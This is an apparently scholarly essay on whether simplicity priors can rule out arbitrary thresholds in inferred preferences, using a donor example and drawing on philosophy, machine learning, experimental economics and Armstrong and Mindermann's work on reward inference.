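Lewis also uses natural properties to explain what it is for someone to have one desire rather than another. He asks how to assign beliefs and desires to a person, given all the causes and effects of her inner states. The main constraint is fit, meaning that the beliefs and desires must make sense of what she would do. In his simplified model, C gives a probability to each possible world (a complete way things might be), and V gives each world a desirability score. C and V fit the person if, whatever evidence she received, she would choose an action whose expected V is at least as high as that of any alternative.

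Lewis shows that fit leaves far too many interpretations open. Worlds in which the person's evidence and behaviour are exactly the same form a group, and fit depends only on each group's total probability and its average desirability, weighted by probability. An interpreter can therefore swap the values of C and V between worlds in the same group without affecting fit.

Suppose the donor never visits the charity's clinics. In one world the patients recover. In another, which looks the same to her, they die and the charity fakes its reports. A sensible interpretation gives recovery a 99% probability and a desirability of 10, and gives death a 1% probability and a desirability of −10. The average desirability, weighted by probability, is 9.8. Now swap both the probabilities and the desirabilities between the two worlds. On this interpretation she is 99% sure that the patients die, and she wants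 them to. The average is still 9.8, so she writes the same cheques. Armstrong and Mindermann found a related ambiguity in models that infer reward functions from behaviour.

To exclude such readings, Lewis adds principles of charity, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life. Naturalness is part of charity. In his example, an interpreter should ascribe a basic desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

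Lewis's presumption can be overturned. He allows that someone might take up quaddition to tease philosophers, and an interpreter should then say that this person intends to quadd. But that reading needs positive support from the person's thoughts or conduct, while addition "can win by default". A donor who resolved to stop at 7,413 would likewise have a real preference that switches at that number. In this respect, the presumption works like a soft simplicity penalty.

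Lewis's view differs in being about what gives a desire its content, not a psychological prediction that people will want fairly natural things. He holds that a desire has whatever content the best interpretation gives it, and that naturalness is one of the things that make an interpretation good. This answers Kripke's question about the donor. If nothing in her make-up favours "quounts" over "counts", then she values each person, and there is no hidden fact that an interpreter might have missed.

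It does much less for a designer whose system has seen 500 donations. Lewis's interpreter knows how the donor would react to any evidence, including an offer to save the 7,414th person. If she would refuse that offer, an interpretation has to make sense of the refusal, even if the resulting desire is unnatural. The interpreter uses charity only to choose among readings that already fit, and the designer lacks most of the facts that determine fit. Lewis notes that a person who reached the large numbers might neither add nor quadd, but put the homework aside and complain that it was too hard. The donor might respond similarly to very large numbers of people.

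Philosophers disagree about how much of this account depends on naturalness. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) argues that naturalness has only a limited role and that Lewis could have dropped it without much damage. Lewis had largely completed his theories of language and mind before he came to believe in natural properties, around 1983. Schwarz also points out that a basic desire for a saucer of mud is bizarre, although mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup. Ordinary principles about what people want already exclude the desire for mud, and they could also exclude a desire for mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking.

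Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, likewise puts fit first and treats naturalness as one of several tie-breaking factors. He doesn't consider it especially essential to Lewis's view, though he quotes Lewis saying in 1994 that "especially gruesome gerrymanders" are, at first sight, ineligible as contents of belief and desire. Elliott also stresses that Lewis interprets a mental state by its normal role in a whole population, so the donor's concern for people would get its content partly from what the same state does in other humans.

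Williams, who is mainly concerned with language, gives naturalness a larger role. In 1975 Lewis held that the correct account of what words mean is the best one by our usual standards, and he worried that this made meaning less than objective. Williams reads Lewis's later appeal to natural properties as a way to make simplicity, one of those standards, objective.

Lewis wrote in 1983 that we have "no notion how to solve the problem of interpretation" if all properties are equally eligible, which is hard to square with the view that naturalness plays no essential role in his account. Schwarz may still be right that the account would work without naturalness, and the difference matters for thresholds. If the presumption rests on the canonical language, every extra clause counts against an interpretation, including one that places a switch at a familiar age or a round number. If it rests on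 what people find intelligible in one another, a familiar cut-off might raise no suspicion, while a cut-off of 7,413 would still need an explanation.

### The learner's own concepts

Endress proposes that a measure of complexity meant to predict what people learn should start from the representations and operations people actually have, which he calls primitives. Without a list of these, he argues, nobody can tell from description length alone which of two learning problems is easier.

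He supports this with cases in which formal simplicity doesn't predict how easily something is noticed or learned. People notice symmetry in a figure more easily than they notice a repeated shape, although symmetry requires an extra operation, since the second shape has to be flipped as well as copied. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness but have great difficulty associating a taste with pain, although the two associations are equally complex in formal terms.

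The choice of primitives can also change the output of a learner that minimises description length. Endress imagines a child who hears "Mama, Papa!" and has to work out where the words begin and end. He uses a published model of word learning to compare two learners that hear this same speech and apply the same penalty. He finds that a learner whose basic units are individual speech sounds would settle on "Ma" and "Pa", while one whose basic units are syllables would be undecided between those and "Mama" and "Papa".

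These examples concern perception and language, so they don't establish which concepts are basic to human concern, but they do make the dispute over "counts" and "quounts" an empirical question. It would be very surprising if any human brain had a basic concept that changed at the 7,413th person. A basic distinction between relatives and strangers, or between one person and a crowd, is much more plausible. Switching rules at a boundary the brain already treats as basic would add little complexity to a person's preference function, even if an observer with different concepts found the boundary arbitrary.

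Researchers have to identify the primitives independently, though. Endress notes that one could infer them from what people find easy. But it would be circular to then use those primitives to show that people find simple things easy. The inferred primitives would have to predict how people learn something new, and experiments on human concept learning can test this.

A simplicity penalty therefore counts against gerrymandered preferences only relative to a set of basic concepts. These are the donor's concepts when the penalty applies to how she acquires her preferences, and the observer's when it applies to how the observer estimates them. A machine that represented "quounts" as a single feature would wrongly infer from the donor's 500 gifts that her preferences switch, because the switch would make its model of her simpler.

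## How other measures of simplicity treat a switch

No program can compute description lengths exactly, so practical learners usually penalise something easier to measure, such as how steeply a function changes or how many pieces it has. The donor's switch often scores differently on these measures than on description length, and its score also varies among them.

To compare them, let v(n) be the value the donor places on saving the nth person. If each person counts, v(n) is 1 for everyone. With her switch, v(n) is 1 up to the 7,413th person and 0 from there on, so the graph of v has a single step of height h = 1 at t = 7,413.

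### Slope and total variation

A smoothness penalty charges a function for changing quickly. A common version squares the slope at every point and adds up the results. If v falls by h along a straight ramp w people wide, its slope is h/w over a distance of w, which gives a penalty of

(h/w)² × w = h²/w

A fall from 1 to 0 gets a penalty of 0.001 if it is spread over 1,000 people and 0.1 if it is spread over 10. People come in whole numbers, so the sharpest fall the donor can have is from one person to the next, which gets a penalty of 1. On a continuous scale, such as time or money, the penalty grows without limit as the fall gets narrower, so a learner that uses this penalty never learns an exact jump.

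Enough data can still outweigh the penalty. Suppose an observer has one noisy measurement of v for every person on both sides of the threshold, and picks the curve that minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ times the penalty. If the donor really has the switch, the fitted curve will drop over roughly √λ people on each side of it. With λ at 10,000, the observer would on average estimate 0.82 for the 7,313th person, 0.5 for the 7,413th and 0.18 for the 7,513th. With a hundred measurements per person, the drop spans roughly ten people on each side instead of a hundred. Adding more measurements can bring the curve as close to a perfect step as he likes, though it never becomes one.

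Total variation adds up the size of every rise and fall, regardless of how quickly each one happens. A drop from 1 to 0 has a total variation of 1 whether it happens over one person or a thousand. A hundred drops of 0.01 also add up to 1. A preference function that switched between 1 and 0 ten times would have a total variation of 10.

Neither penalty depends on t, so a threshold at 7,413 gets the same penalty as one at 10,000. Unlike description length, both depend on how much the value changes. If each further person saved made the outcome worse, so that v dropped from 1 to −1 instead of 0, total variation would double and the squared-slope penalty would quadruple.

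The penalties lead to different guesses when there is a gap in the data. Suppose the observer knows that v is 1 up to the 500th person and 0 from the 9,000th, but has no data in between. With a squared-slope penalty, he guesses a straight line, on which the 5,000th person is worth 0.47. With total variation, he can't settle on one guess, because every path that never rises has a penalty of 1, including a step at 501, a step at 7,413 and the straight line.

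The result also depends on which function the observer penalises. Suppose he applies the squared-slope penalty to the donor's total score u(n) instead of to v(n). Under "each person counts", u rises by 1 with every person, so the penalty for the first million people is 1,000,000. With the switch, u is flat after the 7,413th person, so the penalty is only 7,413 and favours the switch. If his data stop at 500 people, the continuation of u with the lowest penalty is a flat line, and he will infer that she doesn't care about the 501st person. He can avoid this by penalising changes in the slope of u, which is the same as penalising the slope of v.

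### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives a fixed prediction at the end of each branch. The usual penalty is a fixed amount per branch. The donor's switch needs one test, "is n greater than 7,413?", which adds one branch. The penalty would be the same for any other threshold and any size of drop.

A tree needs many splits to approximate gradual change. The second donor, whose concern fades, values saving the nth person at 74,130/n dollars. To stay within 10% of her true values between the 100th person and the 10,000th, a tree needs 23 branches, or 22 splits. Judged by the number of splits, the donor whose concern stops abruptly at an unexplained number has much simpler preferences than the donor whose concern fades gradually.

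In the example with the gap, a tree needs one split somewhere between 500 and 9,000. A common convention puts it halfway, at 4,750, so the 5,000th person would count for nothing.

Trees also give a constant score beyond the data. If an observer fits a tree to the donor's total scores for 500 people or fewer, any larger number falls into the last branch and gets that branch's score. His estimate would then have a threshold near the edge of his records, although nothing in the donor's life produced one.

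### Neural networks

A neural network can have a simplicity bias even if its training objective doesn't include one. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found that deep networks first learn low-frequency functions, which vary slowly and have no local wiggles. Such networks can also learn random labels, so the bias affects only what they learn first.

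*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gives a rate for the simplest case, where the input is a single number. In that case, a network takes time proportional to k² to learn a function of frequency k. It therefore fits the low frequencies in the data first and gradually adds higher ones.

A sharp step contains waves of every frequency. A square wave, which jumps back and forth between two levels, is a sum of sine waves with frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on, and heights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. The lowest-frequency wave accounts for 81% of the square wave's variance. A network trained on such a target would learn the general shape early and the edges late. The width of the blur around an edge is roughly inversely proportional to the highest frequency learned, so by the k² rule, making the edge ten times sharper takes about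 a hundred times as much training.

If training on the first donor's choices stopped early, the network could estimate a concern that fades, like the second donor's. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares the effect to an explicit penalty that favours smooth functions. Reward models are usually neural networks, so they may also represent a person's real threshold as a gradual change, though this is an inference from work on simpler tasks.

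The bias also exists in large image classifiers. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured it in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard sets of labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, changes that made a network more accurate tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples, meaning that they varied slowly near the pictures and more quickly elsewhere. This is sensible for sorting pictures, where the answer has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog. It is less reassuring for the donor, because a reward model that behaved the same way would be smooth up to 500 people, where it has data, and could change quickly beyond that.

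How fast a function varies also depends on how the data are presented to the network. Rahaman and colleagues report that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface within the space of possible inputs. Suppose the charity prints its appeals on white paper up to the 7,413th person and on blue paper after that. A network that receives the colour as a separate input can represent the donor's switch as a gentle function of colour instead of a steep function of n. The choice of inputs affects how simple the switch is, just as the choice of basic words did for "counts" and "quounts".

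*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) belongs to a different line of work, which relates the networks' bias to description length. The two accounts need not conflict, but they treat a step differently. A very short program can compute a step function, but the function contains many high frequencies. A bias towards low frequencies makes a network slow to learn the sharp edge, while a bias towards short programs penalises only the unexplained number, not the edge. Anyone who argues that a neural network would avoid the donor's switch because networks favour simple functions therefore has to specify which bias would dominate in that network.

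### Rules that a person has to carry out

These penalties all apply to a learner choosing between functions. Complexity can also burden the person who has to act on a rule, and economists often model that burden with finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states. Each state specifies a response, and each new event either leaves the machine in its present state or moves it to another.

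Suppose the charity asks the donor about one person at a time. "Always give" needs one state, while "give 7,413 times, then stop" needs 7,414, one for each number of gifts she might have made so far, including zero. If two of those numbers shared a state, the machine would behave identically after both, even though the number of gifts remaining is different.

The number of states grows in proportion to t, while the number of bits needed to write t grows only with its logarithm. Round numbers don't reduce the number of states, so stopping at 10,000 takes more states than stopping at 7,413, even though it takes fewer bits. But a switch that follows a visible signal needs very few states. For example, "Give until the charity announces that it has met its target, then stop" takes two.

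Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, measured how much people dislike carrying out rules of this kind. The 275 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, followed 14 rules for typing letters in response to letters that appeared at random on a screen. One rule was to type x until an "a" appeared and then type y for the rest of the round. Each round had 20 letters, and a subject could earn money only by getting all 20 right.

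For each rule, the subjects then stated the lowest payment they would accept to follow it instead of doing a trivial task, typing the same letter over and over, for $2. The actual payment for following the rule was drawn at random between $2 and $6, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. A subject who asked for at least $2.90 wanted 90 cents extra to deal with the rule's complexity.

Subjects paid an average of $0.69 (median $0.30) to avoid the rule that switches once and then stays put, the least for any of the 14 rules, and they made mistakes on it only 1% of the time. They paid $1.00 to avoid a similar rule that switches back when another "a" appears, which took four times as long and had a mistake rate of 17%. Across the rules that never settle, each extra state added about $0.24 to the payment, and each extra transition (a further event to watch for) added about $0.12. So people do pay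 to avoid switches, but they pay least to avoid a single permanent switch like the donor's.

Subjects in Oprea's experiment put a lower price on counting than the automaton model predicts. One rule told them to switch after seeing a certain letter three times. An automaton needs four states for this, but subjects priced the rule $0.49 below a comparable four-state rule that they couldn't simplify by counting. Removing two states would save almost exactly that much, which suggests that they kept a tally in their heads. The experiment only had them count to three, so it can't show how hard it would be to keep a mental tally up to 7,413, though a donor with a notebook might find counting that high easy.

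Subjects also didn't look for the shortest version of a rule. When Oprea described a two-state rule in a needlessly long way, with four states, subjects priced it at $1.79. They priced a briefly described rule of the same kind at $1.00. Description length depends only on the shortest version, so it would be a poor guide to these prices.

In Oprea's experiment, careful subjects who had repeated a hard rule ten times wanted about $0.48 less to do it again, the same reduction as removing two states from the rule. The reduction was about half as large when the letters changed but the structure stayed the same. A donor who had stopped at 7,413 every year since childhood might therefore find her odd rule easier to follow than a more sensible one she had never tried.

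These prices are for carrying out an assigned rule with meaningless letters, so they don't show that people avoid wanting things that are complicated to pursue. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2023), the best strategy for a task was moderately complex, and most subjects used simpler strategies with fewer states, which often earned less. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the complex strategy, so evidently they had already wanted the higher earnings. The donor could likewise have a threshold at 7,413 that doesn't show in her gifts until the charity starts keeping count for her.

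### Simplicity costs that create switches

A person's dislike of complexity can even produce a sharp switch. *Complexity Aversion* (Gu and Chan, 2024) models an investor who ranks plans by expected utility minus a complexity cost, which depends on how finely a plan divides up the possible states of the economy. In the paper's example, which has three equally likely states, one plan pays 1, 3 or 4 depending on the state, and the other always pays 2. The first plan has the higher average, about 2.67, but the investor will take the second if the first's complexity cost is above 0.67.

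In this model, a plan with only two payoff levels never has a higher complexity penalty than one with a different payoff in every state, so an abrupt switch is penalized no more than a gradual change. A plan that pays 2.00, 2.01 or 2.02 has the same penalty as the plan that pays 1, 3 or 4, because both divide the states equally finely. If the three payoffs move closer together, the penalty stays the same until they are equal, and then it disappears. The investor's ranking can therefore change abruptly at that point, so Gu and Chan have to weaken the standard continuity assumption.

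In other models, a preference for simplicity has no bearing on thresholds. *Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) studies a decision maker who worries that her model of the world is wrong and gives more weight to simple worst-case accounts of how it is wrong. The penalty applies to the spread of probabilities in those accounts. Her utility can be any bounded function of actions and outcomes, so a step in it incurs no penalty.

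### Preferences that are too hard to maximise

The time it takes to find the best option may also limit preferences. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which utility functions a person could maximise in a reasonable time when an outcome has many dimensions, such as the numbers of people saved by many programmes. The time counts as reasonable if it grows as any polynomial in the length of the list of options, such as its square or cube, but not if it grows exponentially.

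Camara's first theorem concerns people who treat the dimensions as interchangeable, so that saving 100 people through one programme and 50 through another is as good as the reverse. If such a person always maximises expected utility in a reasonable time, her utility function must be a sum of separate parts:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

The theorem relies on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that there is no fast method for solving some puzzles whose answers are easy to check. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed the conjecture.

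This condition allows a threshold within one dimension. Each uᵢ can have almost any shape, provided that a computer can calculate its value quickly. Camara separately assumes that utility is continuous, which has nothing to do with computing time. Continuity rules out an exact jump, but it allows a drop as steep as you like, as well as the donor's own score, which bends at 7,413 without jumping. The donor could even stop caring about each programme at the same arbitrary number, and her preferences would still be easy to maximise.

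But if the threshold applies to the total across programmes, a donor can go wrong by considering them one at a time. In a version of one of Camara's examples, two programmes must each prepare for a wet year or a dry year, which are equally likely. A programme that prepares for the right one saves 7,413 people, and a programme that prepares for the wrong one saves nobody. A donor whose concern stops at 7,413 people in total should have one programme prepare for each kind of year, so that 7,413 people are sure to live. If she considers the programmes one at a time, wet and dry look equally good for each, and she may choose wet for both. Half the time that saves 14,826 people, which she values no more than saving 7,413, and half the time it saves nobody. On average, she values this result half as much as that of the first plan. For a donor who values everyone equally, the two plans are equally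 good, and she can safely consider one programme at a time.

With 30 programmes and two options for each, there are more than a billion combinations. Camara proves that no method avoids this kind of search in general, because a person who could always find the best combination could also solve a well-known hard puzzle. The goal of the puzzle is to make each letter in a list of statements such as "A or not B" true or false so that as many statements as possible are satisfied. The puzzle becomes the donor's problem if each statement stands for an equally likely kind of year, and each letter stands for a programme with a "true" plan and a "false" plan. A plan saves 7,413 people in every year whose statement it satisfies. A second success in the same year adds nothing to the donor's score, so her expected utility is highest when she satisfies the most statements.

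However, the theorem excludes gradual changes in concern as well as sharp thresholds. Any utility function that depends on the total and isn't a straight line is too hard to maximise, including that of the second donor, whose concern fades smoothly as the total grows.

Camara proves a weaker condition for people who don't treat the dimensions as interchangeable, which allows some interaction between them. For example, a person's choice of city can affect how much she values snow boots and swimsuits, as long as such links are sparse. A limit on the total connects every programme to every other, so it fails this condition too.

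The theorems don't rule out such a limit. They concern how computing time grows with the number of dimensions, and a donor with three programmes can check all eight combinations. Camara also shows that for many objectives that are too hard to maximise, quick methods guarantee a decent fraction of the best result. The resulting choices don't maximise any continuous utility function, so a donor who used such a method would look inconsistent to an observer even if she had a definite limit in mind.

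### The costs compared

The table compares the donor's sharp switch with a fade that starts at the 7,413th person and reaches zero 1,000 people later. The tree has to match the fade to within 0.05.

| Measure | Sharp switch | Fade over 1,000 people | Does sharpness cost extra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | About 30 bits | More, to specify the width | No |
| Squared slope of v | 1, or unlimited on a continuous scale | 0.001 | Yes |
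| Total variation of v | 1 | 1 | No |
| Decision tree | 1 split | 9 splits | No, it saves splits |
| Finite automaton | 7,414 states | About 8,400 states | No |
| Neural network's bias towards low frequencies | Slow to learn | Faster to learn | Yes, in training time |
| Price of carrying out the rule (Oprea) | $0.69 if a visible signal triggers it | Not tested | Not tested |
| Computing time (Camara) | No obstacle in one dimension if continuous | No obstacle in one dimension | No |

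"Simple" therefore covers several different penalties, and only the squared slope and the bias towards low frequencies penalise sharpness itself. Even these give little support to the view that the donor cares about everyone. The squared-slope penalty is 0 for equal concern for everyone and 0.001 for the fade, so a tiny amount of evidence would favour the fade. An observer who used this penalty would be very reluctant to believe that her concern stops abruptly at the 7,413th person, but he could easily be persuaded that it fades to nothing by the 8,413th.

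## Inferring values from behaviour with a simplicity prior

An observer can infer the donor's values only from her behaviour. If she always chooses what she prefers, a long enough series of choices can reveal her preferences, with little need for a simplicity prior. If she makes systematic mistakes, even a complete record of her behaviour doesn't determine her values, and the observer may hope that a simplicity prior will.

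### Consistent choosers

Economists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Many theorems add a continuity axiom. If she strictly prefers one option to another, she must still prefer it after any small enough change to either.

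Preferences over whole numbers of people can't break this axiom, because no other whole number is arbitrarily close to 7,413. Suppose instead that the charity measures its results in years of healthy life, which can take any value. If the donor's score equals the number of years up to 7,413 and drops to zero beyond that, she prefers 7,413 years to 5,000, but prefers 5,000 years to 7,413.001. This tiny increase reverses her choice, so the axiom fails. If her score instead levels off at 7,413, a small enough change never reverses a strict preference, and the axiom holds.

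A lexicographic ranking violates the continuity axiom without containing any threshold. Suppose someone ranks clinics by years of life gained and considers patients' comfort only to break ties. If two clinics each gain 1,000 years, she prefers the one whose patients are more comfortable. If the other clinic gained a thousandth of a year more, she would prefer that one, however uncomfortable its patients were. Her rule is very short, so the continuity axiom excludes some preferences that a simplicity penalty would favour.

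Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask when an experimenter who keeps offering someone pairs of options will eventually discover her whole ranking. They make continuity part of their definition of a preference, because they think no finite amount of data supports meaningful inferences without it. Apart from a technical condition on the options, their main theorem needs three assumptions:

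- The experiment is exhaustive. Its options come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the chooser eventually compares every pair of them.
- The preferences are locally strict. Whenever she ranks x at least as high as y, there are options as close as you like to x and y for which the first is strictly better. This excludes regions where she is indifferent to everything.
- The set of candidate preferences is closed, so no sequence of candidates converges to a preference outside the set.

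Under these assumptions, as the number of choices grows, all candidates that fit the data converge to the same ranking. The theorem doesn't require a simplicity penalty, so an observer who always picked the most complex candidate that fit the data would still approach the right ranking.

Chambers and colleagues use an example with a hidden reversal to show why the set of candidate preferences has to be closed. Someone chooses between amounts from 0 to 1 and always prefers more. Each rival candidate's score falls from 1 at zero to 0 at some tiny amount, then rises back to 1. After any finite number of choices between non-zero amounts, some rival fits perfectly because its turning point is below every amount she has faced. As the data grow, these rivals converge to a ranking in which zero is as good as any other amount. A simplicity penalty would avoid the problem, since "more is better" fits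 all the choices and needs no turning point.

The usual way to get a closed set is to assume that the chooser prefers more to less. Together with a mild form of transitivity, this assumption also makes her preferences locally strict in most ordinary settings. But if only years of life are at stake, the assumption rules out in advance both a donor who stops caring at 7,413 and one whose concern reverses there.

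The assumption excludes less when options have several dimensions. In the version that Chambers and colleagues use for bundles of goods, the chooser only has to prefer one bundle to another when it contains more of every good. Suppose a donor chooses between options that each combine years of life with money left in her account. Even if she stops caring about years at 7,413, she still prefers an option with more of both, because she likes the money. Her preferences satisfy the assumption, and an exhaustive experiment would reveal the switch.

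| What happens to her score after 7,413 years | Continuous? | Locally strict? | More years always better? | More years and more money always better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Drops to zero | No | No | No | No |
| Declines steadily | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rises half as fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three columns of answers cover options that contain only years of life. With such options, the donor whose score rises half as fast ranks any two guaranteed amounts exactly as an ordinary humanitarian does, so her switch shows only when she faces gambles or has to give something up.

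The result also allows for occasional mistakes. If the questions are random and the chooser is always more likely to pick the option she prefers, the observer can select the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of her choices. This estimate converges to her true ranking if the questions cover every region and almost never involve a tie.

The donor's records stop at 500 people, so they are not exhaustive. Chambers and colleagues note that preferences in a region generally can't be observed without options there. There is a partial exception if the donor maximises expected utility over a fixed list of prizes, because an observer can then learn her whole ranking from a small region of lotteries. He could discover how she values 20,000 lives from offers that give only a small chance of saving them. This extends her preferences to new probabilities, but the offers still have to include the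 20,000 lives.

An observer who knows how a person ranks her options may still not know the scores she gives them. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that a sequence of score functions can fit ever larger sets of choices and still converge to the wrong function, even in a theory that gives each ranking a unique score function. For options that pay money in different circumstances, assuming that people prefer more money solves the problem. An observer who can recover the person's ranking can then also recover her beliefs and the value she places on money.

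### How many choices a learner needs

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, consider the easier goal of predicting most of a person's answers to new questions from the same source as the old ones. A theory's VC dimension is the largest number of questions for which it can explain every possible pattern of answers. Under a technical condition, a theory is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of choices a learner needs grows in proportion to that dimension.

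Completeness and transitivity aren't enough to make preferences learnable, even on a single scale. If no option appears twice in a set of questions, however large, transitivity never connects one answer to another, so some consistent ranking fits whatever the person says.

Continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finite VC dimension. For risk-neutral choosers facing uncertainty, Basu and Echenique show that expected utility has a VC dimension equal to the number of possible circumstances. Dropping continuity and the assumption that more is better allows lexicographic rankings, but raises the VC dimension by at most one. They keep the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. In another theory, people judge an option by its worst expected result across a set of probability estimates. That theory satisfies continuity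 but not independence, and its VC dimension is infinite when there are at least three possible circumstances.

An arbitrary threshold doesn't make a theory harder to learn in this sense either. Suppose a theory says that the donor pays for each person up to some threshold and for nobody after that. It would be false if she refused to pay for the 3,000th person but agreed to pay for the 9,000th. Two questions can therefore falsify the theory, and its VC dimension is 1. If the theory allows up to five switches between paying and refusing, its VC dimension is 5. The VC dimension depends on how many switches are allowed, not where they occur, so a threshold at 7,413 is as easy to learn as one at 10,000.

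A theory that allows only one switch can still be unlearnable if it leaves too much else open. Single-peaked preferences, which rise to an ideal amount and then fall, have an infinite VC dimension, although Basu and Echenique say it is finite. Their argument assumes that someone who prefers the smaller of two amounts must have an ideal no larger than that amount, but the ideal could lie between the two. Suppose a person's ideal is 5,000, and an observer asks whether she prefers 4,000 or 6,000, then 3,000 or 7,000, then 2,000 or 8,000. Every pattern of answers is compatible with a peak at 5,000, however many such pairs the observer adds. Basu and Echenique's claim does hold if people always prefer whichever amount is closer to their ideal.

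### Planners and reward functions

All these results assume that the chooser at least tends to pick what she prefers. People also make systematic mistakes, such as putting off things they want to do. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split a person into two parts. Her reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and stands for what she wants. Her planner p is the process, with all its biases, that turns R into behaviour. The result is a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if they produce her policy:

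p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the donor would do about the 7,414th person. The earlier problem of missing data therefore doesn't arise, because the observer would learn nothing from further observation.

Their Theorem 1 shows that any policy is compatible with any reward function R, because a planner can ignore R and output the policy regardless. A system that acts on a person's behalf therefore can't rule out serious errors. Whatever it does, under some reward function its result falls short of the best available by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

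Armstrong and Mindermann use three degenerate pairs to answer the objection that such planners are contrived and that a simplicity prior would reject them. Each pair is compatible with any policy but gives no sensible account of what the person wants. The three pairs below describe a donor who gives whenever someone asks.

| Planner | Reward function | What it means for the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the policy, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and gives mechanically |
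| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in her policy, 0 for any other | She wants only to do exactly what she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in her policy, 0 for any other | She wants to do anything else, and always fails |

These pairs are simple because the shortest program for any compatible pair needs only a few extra instructions to produce them. One short instruction runs the planner on the reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if these conversions, and negating both the planner and the reward function, never add more than c bits. In such a language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7).

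Proposition 8 concerns full reversals. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the negated pair produces the same behaviour, and its description length differs from that of the original by at most c. One pair describes a donor who wants people to live and acts sensibly. The other describes a donor who wants them to die and always acts against her own wishes.

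How much these propositions show depends on c, since 10 bits mean odds of only about 1,000 to 1, but 100 bits mean odds of about 10^30 to 1. A referee of the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NIPS complained that it put no upper limit on a similar constant. The complaint matters less for Proposition 8, because two minus signs are short in any ordinary language. It isn't even clear which pair needs them. Economists describe people as maximising utility, but engineers often describe machines as minimising a cost, and the perverse donor could have the shorter program in a language whose basic operation is minimising.

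A penalty on running time wouldn't exclude the degenerate pairs. The mechanical planner with zero reward doesn't use its reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function wouldn't help either, since each degenerate pair has a trivial version of one or the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these propositions from their definitions, but they only conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this claim, their Conjecture 9, with informal arguments. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay. People in different cultures explain the same act differently, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions, so any particular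 division into wants and mistakes seems to require extra information. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of making this division without finding one. The same referee called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the reply.

### Reversing only part of a reward function

Propositions 7 and 8 don't mention thresholds. A full reversal has no switch, because the donor's supposed wish for people to die applies equally to every person. Armstrong and Mindermann come closer to a switch in a footnote, where they suggest dividing all situations into two sets and using a different degenerate pair in each. The following argument uses only their definitions but isn't in their paper.

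Let F be an operation that leaves a reward function alone in situations that concern the tth person or an earlier one, and changes its sign in all others. Applying F twice restores the original. Now give the donor the reward function F(R), and give her a planner q that applies F to whatever reward function it receives before doing what p would do. Then

q(F(R)) = p(F(F(R))) = p(R) = π

If t is 7,413, this donor wants the first 7,413 people to live and everyone after them to die. Beyond the threshold, her planner produces the opposite of what she wants, so she saves those people too. She behaves exactly like the ordinary humanitarian in every situation, but a system that maximised her supposed reward function would let the 7,414th person die.

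A program for this pair contains p, R, the operation F and the number t. It needs t only once, because the planner and the reward function can share F. If R gives every person a positive value, even a shorter program must include the bits for t, because t can be recovered from F(R). With the earlier made-up figures, the operation takes about 10 bits and the threshold about 20.

A simplicity prior penalises a local reversal much more heavily than a full one, even though both fit the donor's behaviour perfectly. It gives odds of a billion to one against a hidden local reversal at the 7,413th person, but at most about 1,000 to 1 against a full reversal if the minus signs take no more than 10 bits. Making minimisation the basic operation could remove the penalty for the full reversal, but a description of the local one would still have to specify its threshold.

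As with a visible switch, the odds against a hidden reversal fall to about 1,000 to 1 if it could occur at any threshold up to a million. But no behaviour can be evidence for or against a hidden reversal, because both pairs always predict the same behaviour.

Assuming that people are generally competent could exclude the full reversal. A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* proposes accepting a reward function only if the person's behaviour achieves it much better than random behaviour. This test rules out the interpretation that a donor who saves everyone wants them all to die. The interpretation that her wishes reverse only beyond the 7,413th person could still pass if she rarely faces such large numbers, because she does well by her supposed wishes the rest of the time. But a simplicity prior already penalises that interpretation. An observer who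 assumed general competence could therefore use simplicity against the idea that people become perverse at some arbitrary point.

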